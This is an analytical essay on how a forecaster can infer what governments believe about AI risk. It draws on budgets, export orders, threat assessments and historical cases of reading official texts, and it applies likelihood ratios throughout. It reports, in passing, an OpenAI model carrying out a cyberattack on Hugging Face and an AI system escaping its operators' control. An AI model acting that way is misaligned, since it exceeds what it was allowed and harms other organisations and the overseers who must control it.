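Budgets lag behind officials' beliefs about AI risk. When Gates and Szakal gave their presentation in June 2026, NIST was already preparing its request for fiscal year 2028, which starts in October 2027, and Congress was still working on the 2027 bills. The following month, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An official who first became alarmed then would normally have to wait more than a year for new money. The $28 million request must have been drawn up mostly before anyone knew of the attack.

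Congress caused a further delay by passing none of the regular 2027 spending bills before the fiscal year began on 1 October. For instance, a stopgap law funds military construction largely at 2026 levels until 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request*. Associated Press reported that CAISI still had $10 million a year in November.

Lag doesn't explain every gap between budgets and stated priorities, because agencies can borrow or transfer money mid-year. CAISI's loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which Congress created to help agencies update their computer systems. But the fund isn't large. MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* reported that both chambers' bills would add only $5 million to it in 2027, half of what the fund lent CAISI.

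Congressional procedure can also hold a budget below what its supporters want. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, sponsored a bill to put CAISI into law with $20 million a year. He told a hearing in July that CAISI would need closer to $100 million, and said that "the loss of control at OpenAI" underscored how urgent its work was. He had earlier offered an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it, explaining that nobody could yet know the right amount. Transformer's sources instead cited a House rule that bars such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriators, currently $20 million. If they are right, the $20 million is poor evidence of how worried the committee was. Obernolte's statement at the hearing is better evidence, at least of his own view.

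Some spending is secret. Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF* reports that a Senate defence bill for 2027 includes $2.1 billion for a "classified adjustment" to a space launch programme. Outsiders can see the amount, which is 75 times the whole CAISI request, but not its purpose. An intelligence agency could easily hide a $50 million testing programme. Senator Warner described a test of Mythos on classified systems, so some testing does take place outside CAISI's budget.

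A government may also leave the work to companies. CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) argued that technical expertise in advanced AI remains concentrated in a handful of companies, while the government is trying to catch up. Officials who think the companies are handling a danger well have less reason to pay for the same work again. But officials who don't care about the danger would also leave it to the companies, so the choice alone doesn't show which view they hold. CNAS considered the companies' work insufficient because they lack both national security expertise and a commercial incentive to manage risks to the whole country.

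Money can also go to AI for reasons unrelated to danger. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reported a much larger sum than any of those for testing, but that money addresses none of the four AI risks. Some allocations reveal little about beliefs. In NIST's 2026 budget, Congress directed $405.3 million of the institute's research account to community and other projects that members had chosen. That is about forty times what it gave CAISI, but it doesn't mean Congress thinks these projects are forty times as important as the safety of AI.

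Officials sometimes state a concern without adding money to address it. Senate appropriators warned in November that AI models could threaten the financial system by exploiting unknown software flaws at banks. They ordered the Treasury to brief them within 180 days but kept its cybersecurity account at $59 million, the same as in 2026. A briefing is a sensible first step if they don't yet know what the money should buy, but requesting the same one three years in a row would start to look like a way of avoiding the question.

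Suppose a government that feared losing control of AI would have a 70% chance of a public testing budget as small as America's, because of delays, secrecy and doubts about what money could achieve, while a government without that fear would have a 95% chance. Seeing the small budget would then lower a 30% estimate that the US government has this fear to about 24%. If the budget were still this small in 2029, the 70% figure might drop to 30%, and the original 30% estimate would instead fall to about 12%.

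Gaps in staffing are harder to excuse than gaps in funding, because the executive branch can appoint a director without Congress. In April, the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributed this partly to the White House's hostility towards Anthropic, where he had worked. His successor resigned within months, and in November the centre had only an acting director. The White House also stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. These choices are fairly good evidence that senior officials didn't regard an independent testing centre as essential, but weaker evidence of what they believed about the dangers of AI. According to Associated Press, staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which some people thought could bring the centre more influence and funding.

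### Selling chips to a rival

Orders and licences take effect much faster than budgets, and they don't always match the strategies. Despite the intelligence agencies' warnings about China's ambitions in AI, the administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips, which companies use to train and run AI models, to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia said it had since halted H200 shipments to China.

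Supporters of such sales argue that selling the chips keeps Chinese companies dependent on American technology, so a government could approve the sales and still fear Chinese AI. But the approvals show that officials didn't think the danger was great enough to justify refusing the sales altogether. The department's November restriction on remote access to chips suggests greater concern, as does the larger budget that senators want for the export control agency. By November, though, Congress was pressing the department over its handling of chip sales, which gave it a reason to look strict whatever its officials thought. Together, this evidence suggests that the administration worries about China's progress in AI but often puts trade first.

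### The June restriction on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, the American government cut off foreign access to Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models. The Commerce Department used export controls, which usually apply to goods such as chips. The government cited concerns about cyber misuse after the Amazon threat report.

Transformer described the decision as the outcome of a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, his chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the restriction, but the results apparently had little effect on the decision.

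The restriction cost the government little money, though Anthropic lost its foreign customers' business and those customers lost a product. It also worked against the administration's goal of having the rest of the world adopt American AI, because it showed foreign buyers that the government could cut off their access overnight. That makes the order better evidence of alarm than one that served the government's own policy would be.

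It didn't last in its original form. Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access, while another White House official pushed for terms friendlier to industry. By July, Transformer was reporting that the White House planned voluntary standards for AI models instead.

Hostility to Anthropic may also help explain the restriction, given how the White House treated Burns. It probably isn't the only reason, because the administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it.

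Suppose a forecaster starts with a 30% estimate that senior officials thought the new models posed a serious danger of misuse. If officials who thought so would impose a restriction like this 30% of the time, and officials who didn't would do so 6% of the time, the order raises her estimate to about 68%. If officials who were still alarmed would press to reopen access within weeks 30% of the time, and officials who weren't would do so 70% of the time, the quick retreat lowers her estimate to about 48%, still well above where she started. The retreat may also mean that the alarmed officials lost an argument with the others, in which case no single number describes the administration.

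The order is almost no evidence that anyone feared losing control of the models. Transformer wrote that the model went offline, but the government aimed the order at foreign access. Blocking foreign customers would not make a system that had escaped its operators' control any less dangerous. A government that feared the models would have had reason to limit their use at home as well.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

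In June, President Trump also ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine advanced models before their release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The one-page accord calls for each company to have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside audit or evaluation, and a board committee that makes sure problems are fixed.

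The controls are meant to cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and also to stop models from hacking or gaining unintended access to computer systems. The last item is about loss of control, because it concerns what a model might do without being told to. A White House that cared only about criminals and rivals would have had less reason to include it. But OpenAI's models had attacked another company that summer, so a White House that wasn't worried about loss of control might have included it anyway. If a worried White House would include it 70% of the time and an unworried one 35%, its inclusion raises a 30% estimate that the White House takes loss of control seriously to about 46%.

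The accord is weak evidence of the government's beliefs about AI risk, because the government gave up nothing. It creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". Arnold & Porter noted that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what counts as reasonable conduct for other companies too. The companies may have signed because they preferred the accord to a law. In November, the Associated Press reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

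The options the White House rejected are more informative. It could have asked Congress for mandatory testing, but Trump refused calls for more regulation, saying it would hold America back in its competition with China, NDTV reported in *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. His choice suggests that he considers falling behind China worse than whatever mandatory rules would prevent, but it doesn't show that he thinks the risk of an AI disaster is small. Someone who put that risk at 5% would make the same choice if he thought the rules would do little to reduce it and would make America lose its lead.

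On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Trump said it would ensure America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and protect Americans' interests, as quoted in Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Clayton told The Wall Street Journal, "The risk of not being first is high." His three deputies are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's head of technology and the director of the government's personnel office. The vice-president and the defence secretary are also members, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

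*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force adopted its charter at its first meeting on 15 October. It has 120 days to report, so its deadline is 12 February 2027 if the count began that day. It agreed to address cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", and commissioned a study of these risks from the president's council of science advisers. It also plans a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and other problems. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* added that a working group under Clayton and the National Cyber Director would oversee how companies carry out the accord. The White House account of the meeting mentioned no discussion of new laws or rules.

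Setting up the force is weak evidence of alarm, because every senior member already has another job and the group costs little. Putting the head of the intelligence agencies in charge suggests that the White House regards AI as a matter of national security, but its concern could be China, hackers or escaped agents. The words "model control" refer to the danger of losing control more directly than CAISI's budget request did four months earlier. Officials could have changed the language because they learned from the summer's incidents, but also because they noticed that AI had become an issue in the midterm elections.

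Scott Kupor, one of the deputies, said in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* that the government would not just wait for companies to report that they had done their work. He also argued that slowing down would not stop other countries from advancing, because there "is no magical kill switch".

The report due in February could be better evidence than the force itself. Under the charter, according to Hindustan Times, members will consider whether the law should require companies to report security breaches and attempts to get around their safeguards, and what harm excessive regulation might do. The president who appointed them has rejected new regulation, so they would be unlikely to recommend a legal duty to report unless they believed it was needed. A recommendation to keep reporting voluntary would be much less informative, because both worried and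 unworried members would have reason to make it.

Congress may also start to show different priorities. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and more than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, Lau and colleagues reported on 1 December. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, is reworking a bill that would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. The caucus and the bill are statements of intent by individual members until the new Congress passes a law or a budget.

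### Britain's plans for a pandemic

Britain's experience before 2020 is a test case for whether governments prepare for the risks they rank highest. Britain first published its National Risk Register in 2008, and for more than a decade pandemic influenza ranked as the most serious natural or accidental risk. In the 2017 edition, officials wrote that a flu pandemic could make up to half the population ill and kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people. Their scenario for new infectious diseases other than flu had up to 100 deaths.

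Officials' spending was consistent with the ranking. The National Audit Office reported in 2013 that the health department had spent more than £500 million on antiviral drugs for a flu pandemic. In 2016 officials also held a large exercise, called Cygnus, to find out how the country would cope with a severe flu pandemic. An outsider judging by the spending would have concluded, probably correctly, that British officials sincerely feared one.

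The Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by Heather Hallett, published its first report in July 2024. It found that Britain had been ill prepared for a catastrophic emergency of any kind and had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, concentrated on influenza, and paid too little attention to preventing disease from spreading. Ministers virtually abandoned it when Covid arrived. Officials had not built a test, trace and isolate system that they could expand quickly. Hallett also criticised an excessively complicated set of responsible bodies and a failure to learn enough from exercises. Preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal had drawn people away from pandemic planning.

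A forecaster in 2019 could therefore have made either of two mistakes. She could have read the register and assumed that a government with such a fear would be ready, confusing the official position with the assumption officials were working from. Or, had she been able to see the poor state of the preparations, she could have wrongly concluded that officials didn't believe their own register. According to the inquiry, people widely believed at the time that Britain was among the best-prepared countries in the world. A government that sincerely fears a danger but thinks it has already dealt with it sees no reason to spend more.

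Officials could make the same mistake with AI. If they trust companies to keep their systems under control, they may spend very little on the danger even if they think a failure would be terrible. They may also fund the version of the danger that fits an existing category. British officials bought influenza drugs because influenza was the disease in the scenario. CAISI's new money would go to work on hacking and on chemical and biological threats, for which the government already has experts and offices.

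Outsiders had trouble seeing Britain's weaknesses because the most useful evidence was not public. Exercise Cygnus had found that the country's plans were not sufficient for the extreme demands of a severe pandemic, but the government didn't publish the report until October 2020. A year earlier, the Global Health Security Index, an international comparison based on public information, had ranked Britain second in the world for preparedness.

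## How earlier inferences from official texts turned out

That index, which relied on public information, was wrong about Britain, but one mistake doesn't show how often such readings are wrong. Estimating that requires cases where outsiders wrote down what they inferred from official texts, and where secret records or candid insiders later revealed what the officials had thought. Two of the best-documented cases are the American study of Nazi broadcasts in the Second World War and the American argument over Soviet nuclear doctrine in the 1970s.

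### Nazi broadcasts and captured German records

In 1941, a unit of the Federal Communications Commission, the American radio regulator, began analysing foreign broadcasts. The CIA's Foreign Broadcast Information Service (FBIS), which took over the work, recounted the unit's history in an internal memo, *Research and Propaganda Analysis Methodology* (1988). Harold Graves, who organised the unit, did not know how to begin until someone suggested that scientific analysts should classify and count. His staff soon found that they could spot patterns without counting, and they abandoned a complicated coding system devised by the psychologist Jerome Bruner and others. Hans Speier, a refugee scholar who ran the German section, required them to distinguish commentary by how authoritative it was.

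The analysts started from a broadcast and asked what the propagandists wanted listeners to think, and then which policy, expectation or event would give the German leaders a reason to want that. Graves explained this to Congress in 1944 with an example. If a boy is asked who won a fight and replies that his opponent didn't fight fair, his parents know he lost. A burst of German stories about enemy atrocities might likewise mean that the war was going badly for Germany. Unlike the boy's parents, who know how he talks, congressmen didn't know what German radio usually broadcast after a defeat, so an analyst had to show them earlier examples.

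Alexander George, one of the wartime analysts, checked the German section's work in *Propaganda Analysis* (1959). He compared its inferences with captured German documents, mainly the diaries of propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels, and judged 81% of them accurate. That percentage covers only the inferences "that could be scored", according to the CIA's review of the book, *Propaganda Analysis, by Alexander L. George*. George also reconstructed the analysts' reasoning in 20 case studies.

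In one case, the analysts inferred that Germany would not launch another huge summer offensive against the Soviet Union in 1943. *Prediction of Political Action by Means of Propaganda Analysis* (George, 1956) reports that in late May, Washington expected a German attack on a "monstrous" scale. The German records supported the analysts. Hitler's order of 13 March referred only to taking the initiative in certain sectors, and Goebbels wrote in May of a limited offensive towards Kursk. But the battle that began there on 5 July was one of the largest of the war, so a stricter marker might have judged the inference less favourably.

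The evidence was weaker in other cases. In 1942, for example, the analysts noticed a change in German broadcasts to Brazil. German submarines torpedoed five Brazilian ships on 15 August, and Brazil declared war a week later. George found that Hitler had authorised the submarine attack in May, but he found no document connecting the broadcasts to the plan.

The American analysts did worse than their British counterparts on two subjects, one of which was the German V-weapons. When German propaganda began promising retaliation for Allied bombing, the British reasoned that Goebbels would not deliberately mislead his own people about German strength, and concluded that a new weapon existed. They also reasoned that he would not make the promise more than three months before he could keep it, which let them estimate when the Germans expected the weapons to be ready.

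The other subject was where the Germans expected the Allies to land in 1942. Nobody had told the Americans to look for German worries about North Africa, so they kept searching for signs of concern about the English Channel and northern Europe.

George also noted that a government may decide not to prepare its public for an action because preparation would warn the enemy, and no briefing would prevent this kind of failure. A government has most reason to prepare people for shocks, such as an unexpected declaration of war or the trial of its own leading figures, and little reason to prepare them for a victory or a bigger food ration.

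If every inference answered a yes-or-no question and the analysts were equally reliable whichever answer was true, an 81% success rate would give their "yes" a likelihood ratio of 81 to 19, or about 4.3. That would raise a forecaster's estimate from 30% to about 65%, which makes it considerably stronger evidence than most sentences in a security strategy.

The real accuracy rate is probably lower. If George couldn't score half of the inferences, and half of those unscored ones were right, the overall rate would be about 66%, and the same "yes" would raise a 30% estimate only to about 45%. Some accurate inferences are also easy. In 1971, the Chinese foreign ministry issued its 496th "serious warning" about American aircraft. Nothing had followed the previous 495, so even without reading the new warning, an analyst could have correctly predicted that China wouldn't retaliate.

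### Could the Soviet Union win a nuclear war?

In July 1977, the Harvard historian Richard Pipes published *Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight & Win a Nuclear War* in Commentary. A few months later, The Harvard Crimson (1977) reported him telling students that most of the Carter administration wrongly accepted the theory that neither superpower would start a nuclear war because both would be destroyed. Pipes had read Soviet military writings, which discussed how to fight and win such a war. In an interview with WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, he complained that Americans had treated their own view of nuclear weapons as a scientific axiom and presumed that the Russians shared it.

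Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA analyst who had worked on the SALT arms control talks, read other Soviet texts, including articles from the General Staff's restricted journal. He concluded that the Soviet military had accepted mutual deterrence, in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in retaliation.

Each side could explain away the other's evidence. Time's *Soviet nuclear strategy has aroused U.S. suspicions* reported that the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had publicly called nuclear war "unwinnable" and "madness", but a leader planning to win one would also have had good reason to say that. A Hoover Institution note recommending Pipes's article argued that from the late 1960s Moscow went to great lengths to convince Americans that it thought in the same terms as they did, while Soviet officers set out their real thinking in a dry professional literature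 that was mostly secret. Garthoff's supporters could reply that officers in every country write about how to win, because armies have to be trained to win.

That reply can be put as a likelihood ratio. Suppose leaders who believed in victory would have allowed such writings 90% of the time, and leaders who thought nuclear war was suicide would have allowed them 70% of the time. Someone who thought there was a 30% chance that Soviet leaders believed in victory should then have raised that estimate to about 36% because of the writings. Pipes was far more confident than that. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Richard Pipes* (1986), he described the Soviet drive for global hegemony as the theme of everything he had written about the country, so his starting estimate was presumably high.

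The CIA's *Contrasts in American and Soviet Strategic Thought* contains a third reading from the time. It describes the Soviets as trying to be able to survive a war and defeat the main enemy if deterrence failed, and intending that effort to help prevent war. On this view, plans for victory are part of deterrence, so they can't show whether the planners expected to win.

The dispute affected policy. A member of a secret panel of outside experts told WGBH that the panel had concluded the Soviet Union had a strategy for fighting a nuclear war. President Carter's administration at first rejected this conclusion. Within a couple of years, a second panel, appointed by his national security adviser, agreed with the first, and Carter then changed American nuclear policy in a directive known as PD-59.

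### What Soviet officers told the interviewers

As the Soviet Union collapsed, researchers from BDM, a Pentagon contractor, interviewed Soviet officers, analysts and weapons officials. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) printed their testimony alongside interviews with American officials. The National Security Archive published the study in 2009 with a summary, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009).

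One general recalled a 1972 exercise in which Soviet leaders heard that an American attack would kill 80 million of their citizens and destroy 85% of the country's industry. When an officer asked Brezhnev to push a button, Brezhnev trembled and asked his defence minister, "this is definitely an exercise?"

| Question | What the interviews indicated | Whose reading it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Did Soviet leaders think they could win a nuclear war? | No. A Defence Ministry study in 1968 found that they couldn't, even by striking first | Garthoff's |
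| Did official doctrine allow for victory? | Yes, though no one in the leadership believed that the country would survive | Pipes's, about the doctrine only |
| Did they want more missiles than the Americans? | Yes, because they thought that the United States was trying to stay ahead | Pipes's on the aim, but not on the motive |
| Did they plan to strike first? | Not out of the blue, but until 1980 they kept the option of striking if they saw an American attack coming | Neither fully |

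Pipes was therefore wrong about the belief that mattered most, and Burr and Savranskaya say so. He described the official position accurately but mistook it for what the leaders believed. The General Staff's own studies, which correspond to analysts' judgements in a modern government, contradicted the doctrine that the same officers had to uphold. Their war plans differed from both, because the Kremlin ordered them to plan for using tactical nuclear weapons that they thought had little value in combat. Someone who reads that a defence ministry will "always" keep AI under human control could make the same mistake, by taking doctrine for what the ministry's engineers have found.

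Brezhnev's public statements also turned out to be close to the truth. They deserved little weight in 1977, because he would have made them whether or not he believed them. But readers who treated them as evidence that he believed the opposite went too far.

The BDM researchers partly acknowledged the interviews' limits. Witnesses can forget or remember selectively, and these witnesses also had a reason to look peaceful to American visitors, particularly once their side had lost. None of the 21 Soviet witnesses in the table of contents had sat on the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, so their accounts of leaders' private beliefs are secondhand. About half the pages of Soviet testimony come from two men, General Andrian Danilevich and the analyst Vitalii Tsygichko.

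The witnesses contradicted one another on at least one major fact. Danilevich said that the Soviets had halted work on the Dead Hand, an automatic system for launching missiles after an attack, because it was too dangerous. Several others said that they had deployed it. Since insiders disagreed about whether the system was deployed, their agreement about what Brezhnev believed is not conclusive. Andrew Marshall, whose Pentagon office had sponsored the study, was not persuaded by its claim that weapons manufacturers, rather than generals, drove the missile build-up.

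The testimony is still strong evidence against Pipes's main claim. The officers had spent their careers preparing for nuclear war and had some reason to defend that work, yet they said the Soviets had not thought such a war winnable. Former American officials who had favoured a tough policy, such as the former defence secretary James Schlesinger, agreed. The 1968 and 1981 studies that the witnesses described would be better evidence than their memories, if Russia ever released them.

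### What separated the good readings from the bad

The British analysts were right about the V-weapons because they knew how Goebbels worked and how a broken promise would damage his standing with his own public. Those who misread Moscow knew less about how the Soviet government made decisions. According to the witnesses, design bureaus built more missiles than the armed services had asked for, and factory bosses resisted cuts because they would cause unemployment. American analysts saw the missiles and inferred aggressive intentions. Marshall's doubts mean this explanation may be overstated, but the analysts had no way to test it because they didn't know who was making the choices.

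Comparing texts over time also helped. In December 1978, FBIS analysts checked their files and found that China's warnings to Vietnam contained threats it had not used since it invaded India in 1962. Chinese troops entered Vietnam two months later. A reader with only the December text would have seen an angry statement much like the hundreds aimed at American aircraft. A change of doctrine can also be informative. The Christian Science Monitor's *Deterring Nuclear War 2; The Soviet View* describes how Nikita Khrushchev dropped the claim that war with capitalist states was inevitable, which was hard for a communist leader to do.

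Readers also have to know whom a text addresses. The CIA's *Inferences Based on Soviet Propaganda* separates inferences about the propagandist from inferences about the effect on listeners. Forecasters want the first kind, but they can't make them without knowing which listeners the author had in mind. The British drew their inference from a promise to the German public, whom Goebbels couldn't risk disappointing. Pipes sensibly preferred what Soviet officers wrote for one another to what Brezhnev told foreigners, but the officers had to follow the party's ideology in those texts too.

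The most useful habit was to state a rival explanation and ask what the text would look like if it were true. According to George, the better analysts changed one assumption about the German leaders and worked out what the broadcasts would then have contained. He contrasted this with an early approach that relied on a single regular connection between propaganda and action. Pipes stated the rival explanation that most Americans believed, that the Russians thought as Americans did. He gave too little weight to a less obvious one, that the Russians wrote about victory without expecting it.

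Soviet officials made a similar mistake about the United States. Virtually all of those interviewed had believed that the Americans were preparing a first strike, partly because satellite photographs showed American missile silos grouped closely together and poorly protected. They reasoned that a government expecting an attack would have protected its silos better. American war plans did include an option to strike first, but only on unequivocal warning of an attack, and Soviet plans were closely similar. Neither side gave enough weight to the possibility that the other feared an attack.

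### Does the method carry over to AI?

FBIS gave the strongest reason to doubt such inferences. Its analysts treated any departure from the usual wording in the press as a signal because they assumed that leaders controlled every word. By 1988, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev was allowing open disagreement in the newspapers, and an unusual article was no longer necessarily a signal from the leadership. American documents on AI are much less centrally controlled. Several agencies contribute to them, lawyers and speechwriters edit them, and a garbled sentence can reach the Senate, as one did in Gabbard's testimony. A changed word that would have been alarming in a Soviet communiqué could be an editing mistake in an American document.

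Analysts who read Goebbels's broadcasts correctly could learn whether Germany was building a new weapon, because he knew. But nobody in a government knows whether future AI systems will escape their operators' control, so a correct reading of an AI document reveals at most what officials expect, and sometimes they may have no settled expectation.

This difference is smaller than it looks in the Soviet case. Soviet officials also relied on models and guesses to judge whether anyone could win a nuclear war, since no such war had happened. Their texts still contained enough evidence for Garthoff to get the main point right. But the military had tested hundreds of nuclear weapons and could calculate what one would do to a city. AI researchers disagree about much more basic questions.

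There are also reasons to expect readers to do better with AI documents. Outsiders know who drafts the Annual Threat Assessment, when Congress receives it and which law requires it. They can compare it with budgets, hearings, leaks and former officials' recollections, none of which Pipes could get from Moscow while the argument lasted. FBIS analysts had also worked on less controlled media, including Allied wartime broadcasts and the Polish and Middle Eastern press. When Soviet newspapers became less tightly controlled in 1956, some analysts wondered whether they would soon be out of work, but they found that systematic comparison mattered more. However, the memo's author was proposing to do more of this work and had an interest in its value, and nobody had published a study like George's for those other countries.

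Open governments also face pressures that Goebbels didn't, such as the need to win votes in a legislature. A free press and many outside experts did not stop the American and British governments from overstating the case against Iraq, or reveal in time how poorly Britain had prepared for a pandemic.

The method should transfer best to Chinese documents, because the party still controls official wording in China. Xi Jinping's remark that AI must remain under human control deserves little weight by itself. If Chinese officials use the same phrase for years and then replace it with something sharper, the change would deserve much more weight, as the new threats to Vietnam did. *Big Eagle, Little Dragon* (2012) similarly applies George's approach to North Vietnamese propaganda, with adjustments for culture and ideology. Because the study was made long after the war, it can show that the method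 would have been usable, but not that an analyst working at the time would have reached the right conclusions.

### The cases that survive

George chose his cases because historical records allowed some check on them, and *Prediction of Political Action by Means of Propaganda Analysis* (1956) concentrates on codifying the methods that had worked. Both choices probably make the analysts look more accurate than they were. Inferences about plans that Hitler never wrote down or that Goebbels never mentioned are not counted, and these were probably harder to get right.

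The Soviet doctrine case may be biased in the opposite direction. People remember the argument between Pipes and Garthoff because the texts were ambiguous and the stakes were high. Researchers don't go back and interview generals about the many routine statements that Western readers understood correctly, so the famous disputes make inferences from official texts look less reliable than they usually are. We can't average two cases with opposite biases into a success rate for inferences from AI documents.

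Secret records also tend to become public when a government falls. Allied armies captured the German archives, and Soviet officers talked to Americans as the Soviet Union was collapsing. Governments that survive choose when to release their own papers. In 2009, the American government was still withholding the total number of targets in a nuclear war plan from the early 1960s, according to Burr and Savranskaya.

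Choosing documents in good faith can still shape the record. In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, Garthoff regrets that he lacked the space to cover Soviet civil defence in the documents he chose for a volume on the CIA's Cold War analysis. Those who thought Moscow expected to survive a nuclear war had often cited its civil defence programme as evidence, so the volume's readers would miss part of the case against Garthoff's own view.

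## A worked case: do security agencies take loss of control over AI seriously?

A forecaster in December 2026 wants to know whether the people who assess threats for the American, British and Chinese governments regard losing control of AI as a serious danger. No archive can yet settle the question, so she has to work from the public record.

### The hypothesis and its main rival

The hypothesis is that these analysts privately judge that an AI system acting against its operators' wishes could do serious harm to their country within about ten years. Their judgement can differ from the official position and from ministries' working assumption.

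The main rival interpretation is that when officials write about keeping humans in control, they mean control of weapons. On this reading, they want a person to approve each strike and answer for mistakes, and they aren't thinking about software that acts on its own. A sentence meant this way gives the forecaster almost no evidence that officials take loss of control seriously, because officials who had never considered it would have written the same thing.

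The phrase "humans must remain in control" could refer to weapons or to loss of control, so a reader has to look at the sentences around it. Officials thinking about weapons would probably mention commanders, targets or the use of force, while officials thinking about loss of control would describe a system that avoids supervision, deceives its operators, copies itself or does harm that nobody ordered.

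### United States: three threat assessments

| Edition | What the agencies wrote about AI | Dangers they had in mind |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Deepfakes, AI-generated computer viruses and new chemical weapons, plus Chinese surveillance and Russian fakery | Misuse, a rival's AI |
| 2025 | China's plan to become the most influential AI power by 2030, and Russia's use of AI against drones | A rival's AI, some misuse |
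| 2026 | China's challenge to American leadership, AI in targeting, human control of machines, "risk of AI autonomy" | A rival's AI, military failures, perhaps loss of control |

The 2024 edition shows how keyword searches can mislead. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2024) wrote that advances in AI could have "unintended consequences", but its examples were deepfakes, misinformation, computer viruses and chemical weapons, all of which people make or spread, rather than machines misbehaving. In the 2025 edition, according to Defense One, the agencies were mostly interested in what Moscow and Beijing were doing with the technology.

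The two sentences on control appeared in 2026. In the first, the U.S. Intelligence Community called it essential that "humans maintain control of the machines and how AI is used". The rival reading, that these sentences are about autonomy in warfare, fits this one poorly because the sentence comes straight after a passage on models that produce text, images and video, and weapons don't appear until later. That reading fits the second sentence, about the "risk of AI autonomy", well. The sentence ends a paragraph on targeting, weapons design, uncrewed vehicles and intelligence analysis, and it refers to the risks of "these applications". Defense One also read it as a warning about autonomy in warfare.

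The AI pages probably borrow two sentences from IBM, which complicates this a little. They open by defining AI as technology that lets machines imitate human learning, comprehension, problem solving, creativity and autonomy. This is almost the same as the definition on IBM's public page explaining AI, and the next sentence, on generative AI, closely resembles another IBM page. The word "autonomy" is therefore no evidence that anyone at the agencies had thought about autonomous systems. However, IBM's definition contains no warning about human control, so somebody decided to add one.

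Tulsi Gabbard's March testimony also gives the definition first and human control second, so it is mostly the same evidence as the written assessment. But her office, ODNI, added a clause saying that humans must stay in control of machines that "may threaten to autonomously violate" Americans' interests "across all domains", as well as of how AI is used.

The phrase "across all domains" could support the rival reading because it is military language, which the same testimony uses for the modernisation of China's armed forces. Three sentences later, the office said it saw "likely threats" from AI in battlefield targeting and decision-making.

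The added clause is still hard to explain as a remark about approving strikes. Gabbard's sentence first covers how people use AI, which a commander's approval addresses, and then the machines themselves. The second part is about machines that act on their own against Americans' interests, and it can't refer only to enemy drones, since nobody expects Americans to remain in control of those.

The forecaster can use this to estimate a likelihood ratio. Suppose agencies that weren't worried about loss of control would have published something like these sentences 15% of the time, because they were concerned about weapons or thought a page on AI needed a caution. Worried agencies would have had the same reasons, plus the worry itself. If the worry added 20 percentage points, the ratio would be 35% to 15%, or about 2.3. Adding 7.5 points would make it 1.5, and adding 30 would make it 3. She uses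 a range of 1.5 to 3 for the assessment and both versions of the testimony combined.

### United States: the silences and the new director

President Trump's National Security Strategy of December 2025 treats AI as a competition to win. It says that American technology and standards in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing should "drive the world forward", and it doesn't warn about systems escaping control. The agencies followed the strategy's order of priorities when they wrote the 2026 assessment, but they didn't get their passage on control from it, so that passage is slightly more informative about their views. The strategy's omission is weak evidence of what analysts believe, because they don't write it.

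The latest Homeland Threat Assessment that Ken Klippenstein could cite dates from autumn 2024. It covered the year ahead and what criminals, terrorists and foreign governments might do with AI, so the fact that it doesn't mention loss of control is almost no evidence about whether security agencies take that risk seriously now.

Legislators who receive classified briefings provide better evidence for the rival. In May 2026 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (2026) produced a bill with a title on AI in the intelligence agencies. Its sections include a review of AI used to support targeting, clear labels on AI outputs in targeting, and research on how AI might cause inadvertent escalation. These all concern military failures. If analysts had been telling senators in closed session that AI systems might escape control, the bill would probably have included a section on it. The bill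 also predates the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Taking the strategy, the older assessments and the bill together, the forecaster uses a ratio of 0.75 to 1.

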